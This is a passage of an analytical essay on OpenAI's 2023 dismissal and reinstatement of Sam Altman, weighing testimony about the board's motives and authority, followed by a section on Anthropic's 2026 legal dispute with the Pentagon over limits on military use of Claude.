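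These statements alone are weak evidence, because a board that had acted for ideological reasons would have wanted to give a different reason. They also contained no examples. Quartz (2026) reported Altman's testimony that the directors gave him little more than the same claim and that the firing was an "incredible betrayal". Without examples, other people supplied their own explanations. Fortune (2025) later described the concerns as about leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety", which goes further than the announcement did.

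The directors' choice of successors is better evidence of their motives. Murati ran OpenAI's product work as well as its research and safety teams, so she would have been a strange choice for a board that wanted fewer releases. Shear fits the ideological explanation better, since he had said publicly two months earlier that AI development should go much more slowly. But when he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling the company's models.

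### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever wrote the most detailed case against Altman, a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had already described his concerns to the three directors and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had then asked for screenshots. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not show it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

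The parts of the memo that lawyers asked Sutskever about were mostly about management. One complaint was that Altman had told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another was that when Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever said in the deposition that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint fits poorly with the charge of an effective altruist plot, since it faults Altman for being too soft on Amodei, who later became head of Anthropic.

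The complaint most related to safety concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to review new models. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on taking the model to that board.

Sutskever knew very little of this at first hand. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. He did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and at the deposition he still did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He repeated a claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. In the memo he suggested several colleagues the directors might talk to,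 but he did not know whether they did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The deposition also contains the best evidence for a power struggle. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reported from his trial testimony. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023 for various reasons, which shrank the board from nine to six and reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

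Sutskever's decision to wait was calculated, but someone who honestly believed that Altman lied, and that directors friendly to Altman would warn him, would also have waited. Sutskever had a grievance over Pachocki, but there is no sign that he wanted Altman's job. He also doesn't seem to have planned much for a fight, since he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

Sutskever worried about AI risk. Fortune (2024) reported that he had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to it, and this very likely affected his opinion of Altman. Yet when he tried to persuade three directors, two of whom had close ties to a movement concerned with AI risk, he led with allegations of lying and mismanagement. If the real aim was to slow AI down, he had no obvious reason to hide it from a receptive audience in private.

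When Sutskever was deposed, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him reason to favour the company. His criticism of the board's process is therefore a little less reliable, but his testimony that he had believed the accusations against Altman is more reliable, since he gained nothing by saying so.

### Testimony in the Musk trial

In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, the firing served mainly as evidence about Altman's character and the board's oversight. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict as her own, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether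 OpenAI had betrayed its mission or why the directors had fired Altman.

Both sides chose testimony that helped them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used statements by Altman's former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. A lawyer for OpenAI asked Sutskever in his deposition about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy and that organization's ties to the Amodeis. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's ties. He had not talked to Toner or McCauley very often in 2023 before he approached them about Altman, which is evidence against a long-running plan among the three.

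Toner testified that the directors were concerned about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

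McCauley gave a similar account, describing lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events". She said that other people at the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags.

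*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes that incident and two others:

- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

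Two of these involve safety procedures and the third involves money. In all three, the directors did not know something they thought Altman should have told them.

Toner and McCauley have reputations to protect, and a story about a dishonest chief executive reflects better on them than one about ideology. Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out but left before the firing, gives some support to their account on one point. She testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that ChatGPT was launched without any word to them. Zilis is very close to Musk, so she is hardly neutral, but nobody would call her part of an EA network.

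Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. That claim supports the memo's account of GPT-4 Turbo but does not independently confirm it, because Murati was Sutskever's source. She described her concerns as "completely management related".

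Murati had reasons to play down her part. She gave Sutskever much of his material, then was the first to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By the time of the trial, Murati also ran a competing AI company.

Her written complaints from September 2022 are more useful, because she wrote them more than a year before the firing and apparently shared them with Altman himself. She objected to "constant panic" about projects and to doing everything fast while priorities kept changing. She also complained that doing what users wanted was "not in the DNA of OpenAI". She wanted the company to stop rushing so that it could manage its work and serve its customers better. None of the complaints Field quotes are about AI being dangerous.

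A text Murati sent Altman during the weekend of the firing fits the ideological explanation better. She told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". This is only her account of their thinking, but she had been talking to them and had no obvious reason to invent it. If she was right, the directors were thinking about far more than office politics. But objecting to Altman being in charge of AGI is different from wanting OpenAI to build it more slowly or not at all.

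Altman, who had more to lose than any other witness, rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a research paper about how governments and companies can make their intentions credible. They praised Anthropic for holding back a model and compared OpenAI unfavourably with it, partly because of the way OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Altman objected that a director's criticism carried a lot of weight and could damage the company. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. McCauley also testified about the dispute at the trial.

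Supporters of each of the three explanations can cite this episode. A director with EA ties had praised a rival company's caution in print, Altman had allegedly misled directors about one another, and he and that director were fighting over the director's board seat weeks before the board removed him.

Sutskever testified that he found the article strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's position with Altman, and at least at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, had therefore considered getting rid of the director with the clearest EA background only weeks before they voted together to remove Altman. They evidently disagreed about the proposed merger with Anthropic too, because Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about it and remembered Toner as its warmest supporter. But both had a low opinion of Altman's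 honesty.

The quarrel also gave Toner a personal reason to vote for Altman's removal. If she believed that he was trying to remove her by deceiving her colleagues, she had both evidence of his dishonesty and an interest in acting before he succeeded. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced her vote, and she may not have known either.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

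WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners. It also concluded that the directors' announcement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. According to the summary, the directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

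WilmerHale was more critical of how the board removed Altman. It found that the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Conduct can justify a dismissal without making it compulsory, so that last phrase is not an acquittal, though people sometimes treat it as one. An employer could reasonably either dismiss a manager for repeatedly misleading colleagues or give the manager a warning. The summary also leaves open whether Altman's statements to the board were true. A "breakdown in trust" could mean that he deceived the directors, or that they wrongly came to think so.

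The review has serious limits. The committee that commissioned it belonged to a board on which most of the old directors had been replaced, and the committee later endorsed Altman's return. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, with no documents or interview transcripts. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors on the committee, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

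OpenAI also had a commercial reason to like the finding about safety, because customers would rather hear about a falling-out between executives than a dangerous product. That finding therefore deserves more caution than the finding that the old board's announcement was accurate. OpenAI had little to gain by vindicating directors who had lost their seats, and a new board that wanted to discredit them could have blamed their ideology instead.

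### Why a safety mission makes candour matter more

WilmerHale's finding can be true even if concern about safety affected the directors' decision. They could have thought GPT-4 Turbo was safe and still been alarmed that they could not rely on what Altman told them about it.

Directors of an ordinary company can check what a chief executive tells them against sales, audited accounts and the share price. OpenAI's directors were supposed to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, which no quarterly figure measures. They were part-time and depended on Altman and his staff to tell them which models had gone through which tests. If a safety assurance was false, they might find out only after something had gone badly wrong.

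The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose directors think there is a one in ten chance that an assurance from their chief executive is false. If a false assurance would lead to a $10 million recall, the expected loss is $1 million, which they might well accept to keep somebody talented. If it would lead to a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion. Directors who took AI risk seriously would therefore tolerate less dishonesty than directors who did not, even if both groups had seen the same evidence and neither wanted to slow anything down.

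McCauley's testimony fits this account. She linked her doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the company to her belief that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk on how non-profit boards usually work. One of Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He stated the principle well, although Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. But his opinion proves nothing about Altman, because it rests on the lawyer's assumptions, and Sutskever's deposition shows that Sutskever knew little about the most important one.

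### How well each explanation fits

The board's loss of trust in Altman explains the evidence best. It matches the announcement, the memo, the testimony of both former directors and the WilmerHale review. It also explains why D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had no known roles in EA groups, voted with two directors who did.

This evidence is less independent than it looks, however. Sutskever relied on Murati, Toner testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and WilmerHale interviewed many of the same people. If Murati was wrong about an incident, her mistake could appear in several accounts and look like corroboration. The better evidence is what the directors experienced firsthand, such as learning about ChatGPT from Twitter or finding out who owned the startup fund. These incidents are enough to explain why they distrusted Altman, but they don't establish that he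 lied as often as Sutskever alleged.

A power struggle probably explains the timing. Sutskever waited until the board had shrunk enough to give him the votes, and Toner's seat was in doubt. It may also help explain why the directors did so little checking. But it doesn't explain D'Angelo's vote well, since he had no known quarrel with Altman and kept his seat on the board that rehired him.

The ideological explanation is weakest at explaining what the directors were trying to do. Their first choice to run the company was the executive in charge of its products, and no document or testimony made public so far shows that they planned to slow OpenAI down. Supporters of the explanation can point to Toner's reply when executives warned, after the firing, that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever, who disagreed with her at the time, recalled her saying, more or less, that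 its destruction would be consistent with the mission. The remark shows that she put the mission well above the company's survival, and a director with a different background might not have. Her beliefs could easily have affected how much risk she would accept without having been her reason for wanting Altman gone.

The directors' messages from October and early November 2023 would be better evidence of their motives than anything they have said since. If OpenAI published those messages and they were about delaying models, the ideological explanation would be much stronger.

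## Whether the OpenAI board attempted a takeover

A takeover means gaining control of an organisation that someone else controls. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman already controlled OpenAI, so the dismissal itself was not a takeover, though it could still have been an illegitimate use of their control. They afterwards discussed putting the company under a rival's leadership, which is much closer to what the critics allege. The people who reversed the dismissal also used power over OpenAI, and most of them had a weaker formal right to it than the directors did.

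### The board's authority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders worried about one person or company controlling very powerful AI. In 2017 some of them feared that Elon Musk "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors and employees a limited return. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

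OpenAI (2019) explained that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary, whose main legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board.

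Investors and employees signed papers, which began with a big purple warning box, agreeing that the Charter came first even if they lost their whole stake. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the mission and Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI named Khosla Ventures among its investors in 2019, so Vinod Khosla's firm had accepted this arrangement years before he blamed the directors' "religion" for Altman's removal.

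The board also had clear power over the chief executive. David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance who testified for Musk, said that directors oversee a nonprofit's managers, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important jobs. They may dismiss a chief executive who they decide is not advancing the mission, he said, according to Piedmont Exedra. WilmerHale concluded that these directors had acted within their discretion. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had "the legal ability to fire me".

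The bylaws also let a majority add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *Inside OpenAI’s weird governance structure* (2023), so four of the six directors could remove Altman and Greg Brockman from the board. The two directors with EA ties had not forced their way in; Tasha McCauley joined in 2018 and Helen Toner in 2021, while Altman and Brockman were directors.

The removal therefore easily passes the authority test. The directors had the power to act, but how they used it is open to serious criticism. Schizer also said that directors owe a nonprofit care as well as loyalty, and these directors checked very little of what they had heard.

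### Secrecy before and after the vote

The directors prepared in secret because they feared that Altman would stop them if he found out. Toner said in 2024 that they had told almost nobody except their lawyers. Besides the memo about Altman, Ilya Sutskever had written a similar one about Brockman.

Secrecy before the vote is fairly easy to defend. If Altman had persuaded one of the four to change sides, the board would have split three to three and he would have kept his job. And Kant's test for openness applies to the principle behind an act, not to every step of it. A board can say openly that it will dismiss a chief executive it cannot trust and still keep the date of the vote secret.

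But the directors could have heard Altman's response before finalizing their decision, or explained it properly afterward. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that the board did not give Altman or Brockman a chance to respond, review their personnel files, or ask Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. Yet the public announcement, which Fan and Nguyen quote in a law journal article, referred to "a deliberative review process", which overstated the board's review. After the dismissal, Altman repeatedly asked to attend board meetings, and the directors refused.

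Field reported that Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, texted Altman in the early hours of Monday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The staff and the public heard only the charge that Altman had not been candid. The directors may have withheld the details to protect the people who had complained to them, or because they feared a lawsuit. About 770 employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not give an example to support the charge.

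Murati later testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent. She was right, but she had contributed to the problem. Toner complained that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations had influenced the directors. The staff might have reacted differently if they had known that Murati, who was leading the campaign for Altman's return, had supplied much of the case against him.

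### Who could overrule the directors?

Hardly anyone could legally overrule OpenAI's directors. The Economist wrote that the board "remains answerable only to itself". The directors were supposed to represent humanity, but they chose their own successors, and investors, employees and the public had no vote on who served.

The exceptions were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit, and California, where it held its assets. Both could act if the directors betrayed the charitable mission. This power is substantial, and the two offices later spent nearly a year negotiating with OpenAI over its restructuring. But it is too slow to settle a dispute about a chief executive over a weekend.

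OpenAI's founders deliberately made the board less accountable so that it could resist investors, since a board that investors can dismiss will struggle to put the mission ahead of their financial interests. But the founders could have let someone else review the board's decisions, such as an outside panel or an elected membership. Because they didn't, four people could make a decision that affected hundreds of employees and millions of users, none of whom had a formal way to appeal.

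### The talks with Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the takeover charge comes from the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As Sutskever remembered it, Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

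Sutskever, who did not want a merger, testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that none of them was against it. He said Toner seemed the most supportive, but he didn't clearly remember anyone advocating a merger.

A critic has good reason to find this alarming. Toner had ties to Anthropic's leaders through her former employer, Open Philanthropy, and had praised Anthropic in print the month before. She and three other people were discussing whether to put OpenAI under Anthropic's leadership, and OpenAI's staff and investors didn't know.

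Toner disputes part of Sutskever's account. In a post reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one" who made the call with Anthropic happen. She also disagreed with his recollection that other directors had supported a merger. In testimony the jury heard in May 2026, she said the directors had discussed both a merger and Dario Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

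Toner's denial about the call contradicts little of what Sutskever claimed to know, since he said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. A director who thought a merger was worth considering could easily have sounded supportive to a colleague who hated the idea. The two accounts do conflict over what D'Angelo and McCauley, the other two directors, thought. The testimony doesn't make either director's view clear. The Information reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. If that report and Toner's denial are both right, someone other than Toner arranged the call.

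The timing is evidence against a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. No testimony made public so far describes merger talks before the dismissal, and the directors' first choice to run the company was Murati. The Information reported that the board also approached Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, who took the job. Friedman and Wang would have been odd choices if the directors mainly wanted to put the safety movement in charge. The directors look much more like people who had dismissed a chief executive without a reliable replacement and were running out of time.

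In 2019 OpenAI said publicly that it would be willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization", even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. Its Charter also committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was that close in 2023, so the Charter did not require a merger, but a director who considered one could point to a purpose the company had already stated.

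The board's decision to consider the merger was defensible, but completing it that weekend would have been much harder to justify than firing Altman. The directors were able to rehire Altman, but they could not easily have separated two merged companies after staff had moved, investors had exchanged shares and each lab had seen the other's research. Toner's ties to people around Anthropic would also have called for an independent review before any vote. And a merger between two of the few frontier labs would have concentrated control of AI, whichever of them was more careful. Competition authorities could have tried to block the merger, whereas outsiders had no such check on the dismissal.

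### "Consistent with the mission"

When OpenAI's executives argued at a meeting that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever recalled her wording as even more direct. The employees then quoted a version of the remark in their letter demanding that the board resign.

The remark was a reasonable interpretation of OpenAI's documents. The mission was for AGI to benefit humanity, and OpenAI was a means to that end. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI had also promised to help a competitor under some conditions, so it had already accepted that its own success was not the goal.

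Toner also had a reason to insist on the distinction. *One of the two female OpenAI board members* (Robison, 2023) reports that she said in December 2023 that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her during the crisis. By her account, the lawyer argued that the directors would breach their legal duties if they did not resign and the company fell apart. That argument might worry the directors of an ordinary company, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, so they could not assume that saving the company was always right.

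Her remark is much less convincing as a judgment about that weekend. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued the same work for a company with no Charter and no nonprofit board above it. It is hard to see how that would have made AGI safer. Sutskever had the better argument. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

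### The staff letter and the share sale

More than 750 employees signed the letter, according to Field. They threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the way the directors removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company".

Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. They were waiting to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Robertson and colleagues reported that Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who publicly criticised the company's subpoenas in 2025, had sold more than $10 million of shares by the time he testified in 2026 and still held millions more.

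Employees had agreed in writing that the mission came before their shares, so critics of the letter can reasonably ask whether they honoured that agreement. But their financial interest doesn't show why any one of them signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to Sarkari Forms, she thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever also said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

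Campbell is a fairly credible witness on this point. Musk's lawyers called her to criticise OpenAI, and it would have helped them more if she had opposed Altman's return. She was also unhappy with the result. She testified that the new directors lacked the old ones' experience with safety, and she left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team.

Nobody can say how many of the other signatories thought as she did. Staff had reason to sign if they worried about safety, wanted to sell their shares or liked Altman, and all three were surely true of some people.

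### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. Employees who strike or resign usually risk their income, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. He testified that he worried Altman and Brockman would found a competitor, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other".

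Nadella also said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He testified that he was trying to reassure customers that Microsoft had the computing power, products and technical access to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Robertson and colleagues reported that Shivon Zilis, the former director close to Musk, took the phrase to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Microsoft's control was not complete, since it could not dismiss a single director, but it could make the board's decision useless by hiring everyone who disagreed with it.

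Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Altman's conditions for returning included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval. Altman's texts to Murati show that he and Nadella rejected an arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. Altman also told her that he was willing to walk away if that would help.

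The first new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. In March 2024 OpenAI added three people who had run or advised large organisations, and returned Altman to the board. The Economist had predicted that the new directors would be more sympathetic to investors. The first new directors also supervised WilmerHale's review of Altman, who had helped to vet them, and this was awkward even if they acted honestly.

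Musk's lawsuit called these events a "coup" that Microsoft had helped engineer, and Altman and Brockman had reportedly used the same word about the directors. The word fits neither side well. Employees were free to resign, Microsoft was free to offer them jobs, and Altman was free to refuse to return to a board he distrusted. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman testified that the old board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors. So the reversal also passes the authority test, though only just. Everyone acted within their rights, but the directors gave up their power under pressure from an investor that OpenAI's structure was supposed to keep at a distance.

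Reversing Altman's dismissal was a more open process than the dismissal itself in one respect, because the employees published their demands. But the negotiations over the new board were private, and the texts between Altman and Murati became public only through the lawsuit. The reversal was hardly more accountable. The staff could hold the directors to account by threatening to leave, but OpenAI's users and the wider public had no more say in choosing the new board than in dismissing Altman.

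### How far one board can stand for others

The directors had the votes and the legal right to fire Altman, but their decision was reversed in less than a week. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force", and suggests that OpenAI may have drifted substantially from its original commitments. Altman said on the 2024 podcast that the board's power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice, and called this "its own kind of governance failure".

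This weakens the most frightening form of the boardroom charge, that safety advocates could seize a frontier lab by winning a few board seats. OpenAI should have been an easy case, since the law gave its directors almost complete control, but they could not enforce their decision without people who knew how to build the models or a company willing to supply the computers. That is also a problem for anyone who wants boards to restrain AI companies, because the same staff and investor could have defeated a board that had found proof a model was dangerous and wanted to stop its release.

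The OpenAI firing is still only one case, and the board rushed it. A board that had investigated first, given Altman a hearing and published three examples of what he had done might have kept enough staff support to survive. The episode is also famous because it went so badly. When safety-minded directors privately try to persuade a chief executive to delay a release, they leave no court record, whether or not they succeed, so nobody can tell from the OpenAI case how often such directors overreach.

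OpenAI's nonprofit still has the formal power that failed. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely be supervising themselves. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

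Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. Christiano is a former employee who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and has since advised the US government on AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he has a vote on its board and a seat on its safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He serves alongside Altman and D'Angelo, the one director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat. The appointment suggests that OpenAI does not see every safety researcher on a board as a takeover threat, though Christiano has one of eleven votes and would need five other directors to dismiss Altman, as four did in 2023.

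## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 the US government accused Anthropic, a safety-minded company, of trying to overrule elected authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the company had hidden this behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Seven months later, the administration made the movement a general target.

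### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks and attacks targets without a person involved. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts that the Pentagon granted Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

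That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two limits on different grounds. He wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that if this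 was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

Hegseth's charge is much stronger on surveillance than on weapons. Anthropic's refusal on weapons was mostly a manufacturer's judgment about what its product could do. Its refusal on surveillance was largely political, because Amodei wanted to keep Claude from being used for something Congress might not have banned. Anthropic also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

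### The penalties and the rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th, noting that Hegseth was threatening both to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and to treat Claude as essential to it.

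The government then took four measures, the first two by social media post.

| Measure | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under a 2010 law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Set aside by Lin on 27 August |
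| Designation under a 2018 law, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The two designations had different outcomes partly because the laws define risk differently. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or maliciously tamper with it, and Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three appeals judges in Washington held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition.

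The judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's only written analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem to an unacceptable threat, partly because it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI.

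Lin's argument about the broad measures is much stronger. Banning a company that sells the army boots from using Claude for its payroll doesn't make any weapon safer. Michael also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if the Pentagon suspected Anthropic of sabotage. Before the penalties, a senior official had promised to make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American. The majority's explanation is more plausible for Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, since a customer that cannot get the terms it wants would normally stop buying.

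Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but civilian agencies may use it, and military contractors may buy it for unrelated work.

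### The case for Hegseth's charge

Voters elect the politicians who decide what the armed forces may do, and can replace them, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the government, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Someone who shares Amodei's fear of surveillance might still not want a contractor to settle the matter, because the next contractor may have worse opinions. For example, a company whose managers disliked an arms-control treaty could forbid the military to use its software to verify compliance.

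Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier becoming critical to military operations while still reserving control over lawful uses of its product, because the military then has to plan around the supplier's opinions as well as the enemy's.

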